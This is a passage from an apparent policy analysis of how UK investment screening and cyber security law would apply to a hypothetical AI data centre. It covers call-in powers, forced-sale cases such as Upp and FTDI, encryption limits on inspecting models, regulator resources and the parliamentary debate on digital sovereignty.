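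**Acquirer risk** concerns the buyer's past behaviour, existing holdings, funding and links to hostile states. The government says it does not treat sovereign wealth funds as inherently riskier, but it considers whether a foreign government could compel the buyer to share data or help its intelligence agencies. According to RUSI, Chinese-linked buyers featured in 30% of the deals called in during 2025–26 and American-linked buyers in 23%, so ministers may also call in purchases by buyers from allied countries.

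**Control risk** concerns how much power the buyer would gain. A passive investor with a long record of leaving management alone is less worrying than one that wants seats on the board. Ministers can also add up a buyer's investments across a sector. The fund's 30% stake would raise more concern if it already owned large stakes in three other British data centre operators.

CNI status mainly affects the first factor, target risk. Ministers may consider whether a deal could disrupt or degrade critical infrastructure. The statement gives the example of a telecoms company, where the target risk is high because public communications networks are part of the country's CNI. The statement predates the designation of data centres as CNI by four months, so its references to CNI became relevant to them without any change to its text.

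CNI status makes it easier for ministers to justify calling in a deal for an important data centre, but it does not change the legal test or create a duty to notify. The buyer in the telecoms example must notify because communications is one of the listed sectors.

The designation may have a larger effect on neighbouring land. The statement says ministers are mainly interested in land that is, or is close to, a sensitive site, such as a CNI site. Somebody buying a warehouse next to the 40 MW site might now attract their attention, particularly if the building overlooked the entrance or had access to the same power cables.

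### Five deals for AI compute

The table shows how the Act applies to the fund's offer and four other transactions. To call in any of them, ministers would also need to reasonably suspect a risk to national security.

| Deal | Can ministers call it in? | Must the buyer notify? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund buys 30% of the colocation company | Yes | Perhaps now; yes under the planned rules | Whether the site holds relevant data infrastructure |
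| Foreign company buys land for a new data centre | Yes | No | Whether planned use is enough to create a risk |
| Cloud company leases a data hall | Yes | No | Whether a renewal gives it any new control |
| AI developer rents chips for several years | Probably | No | Whether it has rights over particular chips |
| AI developer transfers its model weights | Yes, if they have a sufficient UK connection | No | Whether storing weights in Britain is enough |

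Ministers can call in the fund's purchase because 30% is above the first threshold. If the colocation company cannot tell whether the current data infrastructure definition covers it, the fund would be sensible to seek clearance anyway. Wrongly deciding not to notify could make the purchase void, which is much worse than waiting 30 working days.

A foreign company that buys a field for a data centre does not have to notify the government. Ministers can take the intended use into account, but they would probably not intervene if the field is far from any sensitive site. They may have few later opportunities to do so, because building on land the company already owns and opening the data centre are not acquisitions, although buying equipment could be. The company could therefore own all of a new 40 MW site without a compulsory notification, while a fund buying 30% of an existing one might need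 approval.

Developers often buy an option on land while they wait for planning permission and a grid connection. Whether an option means that a purchase is "in progress or contemplation" under the Act depends on all the circumstances, including how likely the developer is to use it. Ministers would have a stronger case for calling in the deal once the developer had secured its power supply.

If the developer bought the company that owned the field, the rules on shares would apply instead. A company that owns only an empty field would not normally carry on a listed activity, so the purchase would still not require notification.

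A lease of a data hall gives the cloud company the right to use part of a building, so it gains control of an asset even though the colocation company remains the owner. Many colocation customers have a licence to occupy space rather than a lease, but that should make little difference because the Act refers to any "right or interest", not just property rights.

It is less certain whether a renewal counts as a new acquisition. If the cloud company renews on the same terms, it could argue that it can't use the hall to any greater extent than before. A minister could reply that without the renewal the company would have had no right to use the hall. Extending into a second hall would be a new acquisition under either argument.

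AI chips are goods, so a company can gain control of them by acquiring the right to use them, without buying them. The clearest case would be a three-year contract in which a cloud company gives an AI developer exclusive use of 4,000 identified chips in one hall. If the contract promised only a certain amount of computing power, which the cloud company could supply from any of its machines, the developer could argue that it was buying a service and had no rights over any particular chip.

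Under the government's statement, ministers may consider whether a deal would help hostile actors build technological capabilities. These contracts could do this by giving such actors access to a large block of AI chips, even if the chips stayed in Britain. Ministers also take account of export controls on an asset. A broad interpretation of the call-in power would let ministers call in a huge number of ordinary cloud contracts. But the statement's approach to assets suggests that they would intervene rarely, and mainly where the customer or its planned use of the chips was a serious concern.

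Model weights can be a qualifying asset because they are valuable information, and the Act lists software and algorithms among its examples. The developer does not have to give up its own copy for a deal to qualify. A licence that lets another company run the model could be enough, as could a right to inspect and use its underlying code. In similar examples from the government's statement, ministers might call in a university's licence of AI research to a logistics company, and would probably call in a deal giving a buyer with links to a hostile country access to air traffic control source code.

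The weights' connection with the UK is less certain. Weights qualify only if somebody uses them in connection with activities in the UK or to supply goods or services to people there. The weights of a model that answers UK customers' questions from the hypothetical site would meet that condition. If the developer only stored a backup at the site and had never run the model in the UK, it could argue that nobody was using the weights in the UK.

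It also matters who receives the weights. If the developer copies its weights from Britain to its own servers in Virginia, no other person acquires anything, so ministers have nothing to call in. A transfer to a subsidiary could count because it is a different legal person, but ministers would have little reason to intervene unless the transfer changed who could use the model.

The Act also does not cover theft. It requires the acquisition of a "right or interest", and a thief who copies the weights can use them but acquires no legal right to do so. Ministers could therefore call in a licence between two legitimate companies, but not the theft of the same model by a hostile state.

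## Conditions, blocked deals and forced sales

Ministers clear most of the deals they call in. When they intervene, they make a final order, which can range from a duty to tell officials about new contracts to the compulsory sale of a whole company.

### What a final order can require

Before making an order, the minister must consider the parties' representations. Under section 26 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the order's terms must also be necessary and proportionate for dealing with the risk from the deal that prompted it. If the cooling controls at the 40 MW site were already easy to hack, the minister could use the order to make the colocation company replace them only if the state fund's involvement made the weakness more dangerous.

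Within those limits, ministers can use an order to require people to do, or not to do, "particular things", appoint somebody to carry out or supervise activities, and forbid people to disclose the order's contents. They could therefore keep a buyer out of a building, restrict its access to information, demand security audits or insist on approving directors. The law firm Katten lists information security controls and limits on transferring data or intellectual property among the typical conditions. Ministers can also block a purchase before it happens, or make a buyer sell what it has already bought.

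Orders have a narrower reach abroad than the Act's demands for information, because the buyer must have some connection with the UK beyond being the buyer, such as carrying on business there. A foreign fund that merely owns 30% of a British company might not be carrying on business in the UK, so an order forbidding it to show the list of tenants to its own government could have no legal force in its home country. The minister would do better to forbid the colocation company, which is British, from giving the fund the list.

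Anyone who breaks an order without a reasonable excuse commits an offence and can go to prison for up to five years, as the High Court's *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025) explains. Ministers can also impose a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of the business's turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for the colocation company would be £25 million.

Ministers can vary or revoke an order, and each order must explain how to ask for this. In July 2026, when Vodafone was buying out its partner, they varied their 2024 order on the merger of the Vodafone and Three mobile networks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of CK Hutchison’s 49% stake in Vodafone Three Holdings Limited* (2024). A data centre company might ask ministers to drop a condition after a sensitive tenant had moved out.

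### Orders and call-ins in 2025–26

There were 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, 46% more than two years earlier, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Of these, 1,135 were mandatory and 147 voluntary. The other 42 were requests to validate purchases completed without the required approval.

Ministers called in 60 deals. Companies had notified 54 of them, and officials found the other six by monitoring the market, according to Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*. The table compares the last two years using figures from the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) and Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026*.

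| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Deals called in | 56 | 60 |
| Called-in deals cleared | 35 | 44 |
| Called-in deals from which the parties withdrew | 5 | 4 |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |

Of the nine orders that year, eight let the deal go ahead with conditions and one blocked it. None required anyone to unwind a completed deal. The law firm Dechert suggests in *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) that the government may be becoming more selective. That may be reading too much into small numbers, because there were only five orders in 2023–24. Ministers have made at least six more orders since April 2026, so this year's total could easily match last year's.

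Three of the nine orders concerned data infrastructure and five concerned advanced materials, according to Dechert, though one deal can count in several sectors. AI was not among the three sectors with the most orders. Defence accounted for 47% of the deals ministers called in.

The blocked deal involved assets rather than shares. In August 2025 ministers stopped Versarien, a British graphene maker, from transferring equipment and intellectual property to a joint venture with a Chinese company. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2025) names the parties. The case matters for AI because model weights are also intangible assets.

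### Three forced sales

Newport Wafer Fab, a large chip factory in South Wales, was the first prominent case. In July 2021 the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which has a Chinese parent company, raised its stake from 14% to 100%. Ministers called in the deal in May 2022 and that November ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. They were concerned that advanced chip work might return to the site under Nexperia's control, and that the location would give the company access to neighbouring businesses' expertise.

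The American company Vishay bought the factory in March 2024. Ministers made a final order on that sale too. The Cabinet Office's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) lists the order under the subsidiaries involved, Neptune 6 and Siliconix.

The second case, Upp, is closer to a data centre because it involved a communications network. In January 2021 the investment group LetterOne paid £100 for a company that was not yet operating, and renamed it Upp. It planned to spend £1 billion bringing full-fibre broadband to a million premises in the east of England, according to ISPreview's *Court Rejects L1 Compensation Appeal Over Forced Sale of UK Broadband Network* (2025). LetterOne's ultimate owners were Russian businessmen, some of whom Britain later sanctioned.

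When LetterOne discussed its plans with officials before the purchase, a deputy director told the group that she "could not imagine" ministers calling in the investment, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *L1T FM Holdings Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025). The Act came into force a year later, and Russia then invaded Ukraine. Ministers called in the deal in May 2022 and ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp that December.

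Officials feared that the Russian state could pressure the owners to obtain customers' data, disrupt the network or influence the company's strategy. All three concerns could apply to a data centre operator. LetterOne had removed the sanctioned owners from positions of control, but officials thought the owners might return if the sanctions ended. LetterOne also wanted to keep influence over Upp's board, and told officials it would be "extremely difficult" to give up its right to approve high-value contracts. That weakened its argument that conditions would be enough. Virgin Media O2 bought Upp in September 2023.

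In the third case, ministers relied on a risk to critical national infrastructure. Future Technology Devices International (FTDI), a company founded in Glasgow, designs chips and software for USB connections. A holding company backed by Chinese funds bought 80.2% of FTDI in December 2021, and in November 2024 ministers ordered it to sell that stake. They said the holding company's ownership could be used to disrupt infrastructure containing FTDI's products. FTDI replied that it had few British customers and could not manipulate its products after selling them. Officials never told the company which infrastructure they were worried about.

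Ministers approved a buyer, Willow Vision, only in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026). They attached conditions on payments, communications between the parties and FTDI's future activities because they thought its past ownership could still pose a risk.

Upp was sold about nine months after ministers ordered the sale, and Newport about 16 months after. Ministers approved a buyer for FTDI 20 months after their order. In each case, the owner that worried ministers kept its shares in the meantime. At a data centre, ministers would therefore need to temporarily limit the owner's access to the site as well as order a sale.

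### No published order on a data centre or AI company

Ministers do not appear to have published a final order on a data centre operator, a cloud company or an AI developer. The government's list up to April 2026 includes no such company by name. Later orders have involved chips, marine equipment and defence, among other things. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of Ultra Cyber Limited by Airbus Defence Limited* (2026), published on 2 December, describes the most recent order.

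That is consistent with the three data infrastructure orders in the annual figures, because the legal definition of the sector includes much more than data centres. Ministers may still have had concerns about some data centre deals, since they do not have to publish anything about a deal they clear, and there is no order if the buyer withdraws after a call-in.

Some orders are still useful precedents:

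- **Computing hardware:** In 2025 the American quantum computing company IonQ bought Britain's Oxford Ionics. Ministers required certain hardware and capacity to stay in the UK to support government programmes, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*.
- **A telecoms network:** In July 2025 ministers approved two acquisitions of interests in RETN, on condition that the company tell officials about possible contracts with public authorities. One buyer had gained only material influence, as the Cabinet Office's *Acquisitions of interest in RETN Limited by Laviks Limited and Astern GmbH* (2025) shows.
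- **A government supplier:** In April 2026 ministers let a buyer take over Manx Telecom if the company kept providing certain services to the UK government. It also had to set up a cyber security group under a senior executive, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited* (2026).

Ministers may be less lenient with other buyers. In June 2026 they made an order on a Chinese company's purchase of TTG Global Solutions. Greenberg Traurig cites the order as evidence that prohibition is "now a demonstrated reality".

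### How courts have treated challenges

A company that wants to challenge an order must normally apply for judicial review within 28 days. LetterOne and FTDI's holding company both applied and lost.

When a company claims that an order breaches its property rights, judges decide for themselves whether the order is proportionate. They ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the order helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the company. But they give great weight to ministers' views on national security, so it is hard for the company to win.

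In the FTDI case, the High Court accepted that conditions on the company's management would have reduced the risk. But it respected ministers' assessment that only a sale would reduce it enough, even though the Treasury had disagreed with the recommendation to force one. Some of the evidence was secret, so security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represented the holding company's interests in hearings it could not attend.

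The court agreed that the order lacked proper reasons, and described the relevant text as "largely formulaic, uninformative". It still upheld the order, because ministers did have sufficient reasons and Parliament had not meant every such failure to invalidate an order. An investor can therefore be forced to sell even after proving that ministers broke a procedural rule.

The case also helps clarify when the six-month limit for calling in a completed deal begins. The knowledge of officials in the Investment Security Unit can count, not just the minister's, according to CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*. But the court held that ministers had called in the deal on time, even though an official investigating a different bid for FTDI in 2022 had looked at the public company register, which named the holding company as the majority owner. A public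 filing may therefore not be enough to start the six-month limit for a data centre deal.

Both unsuccessful challenges involved owners with links to Russia or China. An investor from an allied country might still persuade a court that conditions would be enough, but it would have to overcome the courts' same deference to ministers, possibly without seeing the most important evidence.

### Who bears the loss

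The Act gives an owner no right to compensation after a forced sale. Ministers can provide loans, guarantees or other financial help, and must report to the House of Commons if the total reaches £100 million. They refused LetterOne's request for financial help in July 2023.

LetterOne had invested £143.7 million in Upp and had expected to keep it until at least 2028. It told the courts that potential buyers knew it had to sell and therefore offered less than the business was worth. By August 2023 it had only one viable offer left.

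On appeal, LetterOne no longer disputed that the sale was lawful. It argued that the state should pay it the difference between the sale price and Upp's fair market value. The government can take land for a road and still pay its owner in full. LetterOne said that paying a blameless investor would not have made the country less safe. It had also bought Upp before the Act came into force, so it could not have applied for formal clearance first.

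The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in November 2025. LetterOne had been able to sell on the open market, choose any buyer that did not pose a security risk and keep the proceeds. Lord Justice Singh also said that Parliament had chosen not to include a compensation scheme, and that calculating a fair value could have delayed the sale. He found no European human rights ruling that required the state to pay.

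The decision is reasonable on security grounds, since a minister who had to find hundreds of millions of pounds might hesitate to deal with a serious threat. But it means the minister choosing between conditions and a sale doesn't have to pay for the more expensive option. The proportionality requirement is meant to stop ministers from ordering sales too readily, but courts have so far given them wide discretion.

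The state fund should get formal clearance before paying. If it bought its stake for £300 million and later had to sell it for £200 million, it would probably bear the whole £100 million loss. It would also have a weaker case than LetterOne, because it could have notified the deal first. Informal reassurance from an official would not protect it. Katten advises buyers in sectors such as data infrastructure to factor the cost of possible conditions into the price or ask the seller for an indemnity.

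### Possible conditions on the fund's purchase

Suppose officials find no evidence that the fund has hostile intentions, but its home government could force it to hand over information. If conditions could deal with that risk, blocking the deal might be hard to justify as proportionate. The table sets out a possible order. Both the order and the deal are hypothetical.

| Condition | Purpose at the 40 MW site | Closest precedent |
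|---|---|---|
| The fund appoints no directors to the subsidiary that runs the site, and a government observer attends its board | Keeps the fund out of security decisions | Ligeance, where ministers removed the buyer's representatives from a sensitive subsidiary's board and added an observer |
| The fund has no veto over contracts or security spending | Stops it from choosing or delaying contractors | A proposal officials made to LetterOne, which never took effect |
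| A security group under a named executive controls entry to the halls | Gives one person clear responsibility for access | Manx Telecom |
| The company gives the fund financial results but not tenant lists, door logs or power readings | Limits what the fund's government could learn | FTDI's 2026 order, which restricted communications |
| An independent monitor audits the site every year | Checks that the company is following the order | FTDI's 2024 order, which provided for a monitoring trustee |
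| The company tells officials before agreeing a contract with a public authority | Lets them reconsider the risk as customers change | RETN |
| The company maintains the capacity that public services use | Prevents the fund from running the site down | Oxford Ionics and Manx Telecom |

The condition on vetoes would probably be the hardest to negotiate. In a British company, a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can normally block special resolutions, such as changes to the company's constitution. The fund might accept limits on this veto in security matters but insist on keeping it for decisions that affect its investment. If it refused any meaningful limits, as LetterOne did over contracts, ministers would have a stronger case for blocking the purchase.

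The conditions on information would need careful drafting. Investors usually want to know who the largest customers are, because losing one could wipe out much of the company's profit. The company could report how much of its income came from its largest tenant without naming the tenant or saying which hall it used.

### Why the order would not control the chips

These conditions would limit the fund's influence over the building's operator, which cannot log in to the servers. None of them would determine which customers the cloud company accepts or what the AI developer runs.

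Ministers could try to extend the order to the cloud company, because the Act lets them impose requirements on any "person, or description of person". The requirements would still have to address a risk arising from the fund's purchase. An order to encrypt the storage drives might qualify if contractors chosen by the fund could get physically close to them. An order to stop training a dangerous model almost certainly would not, because the danger would not depend on who owned 30% of the landlord.

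The power to appoint someone to "conduct" activities comes closest to day-to-day control. A minister could perhaps appoint someone to run the colocation company's entry system if the company could not keep the fund's staff out. That person could decide who entered the halls but would have no password for the machines inside.

An order could control the chips more directly if the fund were buying them or leasing them for its own use. Ministers might then require the chips to stay in Britain, or forbid the fund to rent them to certain customers. The cloud company would still decide which job ran on which machine each day. To stop one of those jobs in an emergency, ministers would have to use a national security direction instead, which they could issue only if the Bill became law.

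## Practical and legal limits on using the powers

A minister can have clear legal authority over a data centre but be unable to read an AI model hosted there or keep the model in the country. Encryption can lock out everyone except the developer, whose engineers may be abroad. Regulators also have few specialist staff, companies can challenge decisions in court, and Britain relies on the foreign firms it might need to confront.

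### Encryption and confidential computing

Cloud companies normally encrypt the drives that hold their customers' files, so an inspector who copies a drive also needs the key to read it. The cloud company at the hypothetical site can decrypt the files if it holds the key, but if the AI developer keeps the key on its own systems in the United States, the inspector cannot read the files without the developer's help.

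Drive encryption doesn't protect a model while it is running. To run the model, the server must decrypt the weights into memory, which anyone who administers the server can normally read. The cloud company's engineers could therefore probably copy the weights of a running model even if they could not read the drives.

Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. The hardware isolates the customer's work and encrypts its data in the server's main memory, using keys that the cloud company cannot obtain. A typical system works as follows:

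1. The cloud company starts a protected area on its processors and AI chips.
2. The hardware produces a signed report identifying itself and the software it has loaded, a step known as attestation.
3. The developer's own system checks the report.
4. If the report is correct, the developer's system sends the key that unlocks the weights, and the chips decrypt them inside the protected area.

The cloud company can still switch the machines off, but neither its engineers nor an inspector using their access can read the model any longer. An information notice to the company would not help either, because the company has never had the key.

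Researchers have extracted secrets from protected servers by fitting cheap equipment between the processor and its memory. An intelligence agency with access to the data hall might be able to do the same, but a regulator checking the cloud company's security would struggle to justify trying. Surveillance law, including the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, provides separate powers to obtain communications and data.

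Without reading the model, an inspector could still compare the cloud company's records of how much data leaves the chips with the hall's power readings. Together, these might suggest that somebody was training a large model, but not what the model could do.

Attestation could even help an inspector, because the signed report contains a fingerprint of the software. The inspector could use it to check that the chips had loaded the version the developer said they had, but would need the developer's cooperation to get a fingerprint to compare it with.

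### Moving or deleting a model from abroad

The developer's engineers can manage its files in Britain from California. If the model weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. The developer would rarely need to hurry, since it normally has copies elsewhere.

Deleting the weights can be even quicker. If they are encrypted, the developer only has to destroy every copy of the key, which can take seconds. The encrypted weights would still be on the drives in Britain, but nobody could read them.

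Warning the developer in advance is therefore risky if ministers want to preserve evidence. Under Part 4 of the Bill, a minister could secretly direct the cloud company to copy the developer's drives and block deletions, if the legal test was met. But the cloud company could not stop the developer from destroying a key held in the United States. The most useful surviving evidence might be the cloud company's own logs.

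Enforcement abroad is also difficult. A British court can act against a company's assets in Britain, but American courts do not normally collect another government's fines. The cloud company has a large British business to protect, while the developer may have only some subscribers and a contract for chips. The threat of losing those might influence the developer more than a fine it could refuse to pay.

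Natalie Black, Ofcom's director for infrastructure, told MPs in February that regulating global companies was a daily challenge. She wanted British requirements to be clear enough to give companies "no excuse to argue exceptionalism", according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)* (2026).

Clear rules would not help a company whose own government had ordered it to break them. Chung Ching Kwong, an analyst at the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, told the same committee that Chinese suppliers must cooperate with their state when it asks. A British fine would worry them less than losing their business in China. American companies have more legal protection against their government, but they could face the same conflict. If the US government forbade the developer to give its weights to a foreign government, the developer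 would almost certainly obey.

### What cutting the power can do

Officials can cut the power without the developer's cooperation, but disconnecting the site from the grid would not be enough, because batteries would take over immediately and the generators would start soon afterwards. The colocation company would also have to disconnect the hall from its back-up supply.

Everything in the hall would then stop. If the developer was training a model, it would lose the work done since it last saved its progress, perhaps a few hours' worth. It could resume at another site if it had a copy of the saved model and enough chips there. If the model was serving customers, the developer might already be running it in several countries. Its software could redirect customers' requests to those other sites, and British users might notice only slower answers.

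Cutting the power can also destroy evidence. The servers would lose the contents of their memory, including any decrypted weights and traces of what an AI agent was doing at that moment. If only the developer held the decryption key, investigators could not read the drives. When there is time, it is usually better to disconnect the machines from the network and leave them running. This keeps the memory intact and stops an agent from reaching other systems through that network, but it normally requires the cloud company's help.

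The state has more lasting control over chips than over models, because nobody can send chips abroad over the internet. A developer that lost access to several thousand chips would have to find replacements, which could take months if they were scarce. Shutting down a data hall could therefore seriously delay a training run, but it would do much less to contain a model that had already spread.

### Whether the regulators have enough staff

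Narayan told MPs in June that the government had removed the Secretary of State as joint regulator of data centres to simplify administration and strengthen accountability (Hansard). This leaves Ofcom as the sole regulator, so it would need enough expertise to do the job alone.

Three regulators described their resources to the Commons committee on 3 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) appears in the Bill as the Information Commission.

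| Regulator | Main responsibility under the Bill | Cyber regulation staff | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Cloud companies and managed service providers | About 15 | Roughly double |
| Ofcom | Data centres and other digital infrastructure | No figure given | Tens of extra staff |
| Ofgem | Energy | 43 | Little change |

They gave staff numbers rather than budgets. Black said that Ofcom could not be precise until secondary legislation settled the details.

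The ICO has the hardest job. It had about 550 registered providers, or roughly 37 for each member of the team, and expected its sector to become "massively larger" once managed service providers joined. Doubling the team would lower that ratio only if the number of providers less than doubled. Ian Hulme of the ICO said it currently works reactively, in line with government guidance. To supervise providers proactively, it would need more skilled staff, new systems, and government funding until industry fees could cover the cost.

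Ofcom's task looks more manageable. Because ten operators control most of the capacity, a few dozen specialists could get to know the most important companies well. Ofcom can also build on its existing telecoms security team, about 60% of whom came from the private sector. However, the ICO is responsible for the cloud companies, which know far more than the building operators about who is using AI chips.

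Recruitment may be as serious a problem as funding. Hulme said that regulators and the companies they regulate were "fishing in the same pond". Chris Anley of NCC Group told MPs that almost a third of the government's cyber security posts were vacant (TheyWorkForYou, 2026). Inspecting hosted AI compute requires even rarer skills, such as checking an attestation report or telling from network records whether somebody has copied a model. The AI Security Institute has people who could help, but it has no inspection powers of its own.

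Small teams can also lose months to legal arguments. Hulme warned that vague definitions would leave the ICO arguing with companies over whether the rules covered them. A fixed block of chips at the hypothetical site could easily cause such a dispute.

Some evidence suggests that regulators will use their powers. Stuart Okin of Ofgem said that Ofgem had used every enforcement tool available to it over seven years, including fines. Hulme expected the ICO to work with companies first and use its full powers only in the most serious cases. This approach is sensible when a company has just been attacked and needs to speak openly, but it depends on the regulator having enough expertise to know when the company is hiding something.

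The Liberal Democrats proposed that ministers consult regulators and companies about their resources within a year of the Bill becoming law, and publish the findings (UK Parliament). MPs did not vote on the proposal.

### Court challenges and compensation

A company that objects to an order may be able to seek judicial review, rely on its property rights under the Human Rights Act 1998 or bring a claim under an investment treaty. Property rights and treaty claims are more likely than judicial review to lead to compensation.

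In a judicial review, the judge can cancel an unlawful decision, or suspend a disputed one while the case continues. A company that wins is not automatically entitled to damages. A suspension could come too late if the company had only hours to comply, and a judge would be reluctant to grant one while ministers were warning of an attack.

The Human Rights Act protects the property of companies, including foreign ones, and allows courts to award damages. If the state takes property outright, it normally has to pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. If it only restricts how the owner uses the property, it often pays nothing. The state may not compensate an owner even for a forced sale, as in LetterOne's case.

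At the 40 MW site, the cloud company would probably receive no compensation for a six-hour shutdown that stopped a real attack. It would have a much stronger claim if the government took its chips for public use. Ministers have a separate power to requisition property by making temporary regulations under emergency legislation, mainly the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

Model weights are harder to value. If officials took a copy, the developer could still sell access to the original. But if the officials' copy leaked, competitors could run the model without paying, and the developer might lose billions of pounds. The developer could claim damages if a court found that taking the copy had been disproportionate.

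Investment treaties let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration. They typically require the government to treat investors fairly and compensate them for expropriation. Tribunals usually award money rather than cancel the government's decision. In 2022 Huawei took Sweden to arbitration under an investment treaty after Sweden excluded its equipment from 5G networks.

Britain has investment treaties with dozens of countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, but not with the United States. The two American companies could therefore bring a treaty claim only if they had invested through a subsidiary in a country with a suitable treaty. The state fund's rights would depend on its home country. These treaties generally protect investments that already exist, so the fund would have a stronger claim if ministers forced it to sell its 30% stake than if they had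 blocked the purchase. Even then, a tribunal might accept that forcing the sale was a legitimate security measure and award nothing.

### Dependence on foreign technology

Ministers may also hesitate to use the powers because Britain needs the companies concerned. The leading AI chips are mostly American designs made in Taiwan, and the strongest models available in Britain are American. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft have 70–80% of the public cloud market, according to a competition regulator's estimate that Chi Onwurah cited in the June debate. She had been asking for seven years how much the government itself depended on the two companies, and said nobody in government was keeping track.

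The United States could exploit this dependence. Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026) records a warning in the Commons that Washington could put British companies on a trade blacklist and cut off their access to cloud services, software and AI tools. US export rules can also cover chips made abroad with American technology. These rules have already influenced British policy. The UK decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks after new US restrictions on the company's chip supply.

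The Open Rights Group's *Digital Sovereignty Cybersecurity Bill Briefing* (2026) gives a more recent example, saying Microsoft switched off services to the International Criminal Court on the Trump administration's orders. Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court as a whole. The US government's withdrawal of foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 is stronger evidence because it directly affected an AI model.

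The risk of retaliation depends on what ministers order. If they directed the cloud company to suspend an account being used to attack hospitals, the company would have its own reasons to comply and the US government would have little reason to object. A demand for the weights of a leading American model would be far more provocative. The US government might respond by further restricting Britain's access to such models. Britain could then have a copy of one model but no access to its successors, including those it needs for cyber defence.

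Using the powers could also deter investment, and private companies will have to build most of the extra data centre capacity Britain needs. They already face long waits for grid connections and, according to research cited by Hewitt, power costs four times as high as in the United States. Ordinary security duties are unlikely to drive many of them away, particularly as the EU regulates data centres too. A secret order that a company thought arbitrary could do more damage, because other investors would not know whether they might receive one too.

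But dependence on a few foreign companies is also a reason for Britain to have these powers, because it has more to lose when one of them fails or refuses to help. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) describes reliance on overseas suppliers as a weakness that adversaries could exploit, and the government as "worryingly comfortable" with the public sector's dependence on a few large providers. Complete independence is unrealistic because not even the United States or China controls every layer of its technology, as Holmes told the Lords in *Digital and Technology Policy*. Ministers therefore have to decide how much risk to accept and where to accept it.

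### The vote on a digital sovereignty strategy

On 16 June 2026 MPs voted on whether to require ministers to set out those choices. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, proposed new clause 13, which would have given the government 12 months to publish a digital sovereignty strategy. The strategy would have covered foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology in the systems of every kind of company the Bill regulates. It would also have had to include a commitment to prioritise British technology.

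MPs rejected the clause by 255 votes to 77. Supporters included 56 Liberal Democrats and all five Greens but no Labour MPs, and the Conservatives did not vote, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026). Onwurah voted against it, although the committee she chairs had called for a sovereignty strategy less than two weeks earlier, according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026).

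Narayan did not address the clause directly in his reply to the debate, and came closest to explaining the government's position when answering related proposals. He opposed a published review of foreign state ownership, saying it would give "valuable insight for our adversaries" and that checking every regulated company within six months would take too many resources. On communications components made abroad, he said the Bill deliberately avoided singling out technologies and that ministers had other tools, including the NSI Act, procurement law and requirements to diversify suppliers.

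The concern about adversaries is a reasonable objection to publishing a list of specific weaknesses, but it is less persuasive against publishing a general strategy, because ministers could leave out sensitive details. The other tools don't replace a strategy. Ministers can use the NSI Act to examine the state fund's purchase, but not to decide how many hospitals should rely on the same American cloud company.

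Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, objected that full sovereignty was impossible in a global market and said Britain should instead aim to make itself indispensable to other countries' supply chains. Collins replied that the clause required only a strategy, not that everything be British. She understated the requirement, because the commitment to prioritise British technology would have applied whatever the government's assessment found. The commitment might have achieved very little for AI chips, since nobody makes a British alternative at the scale a data centre operator needs.
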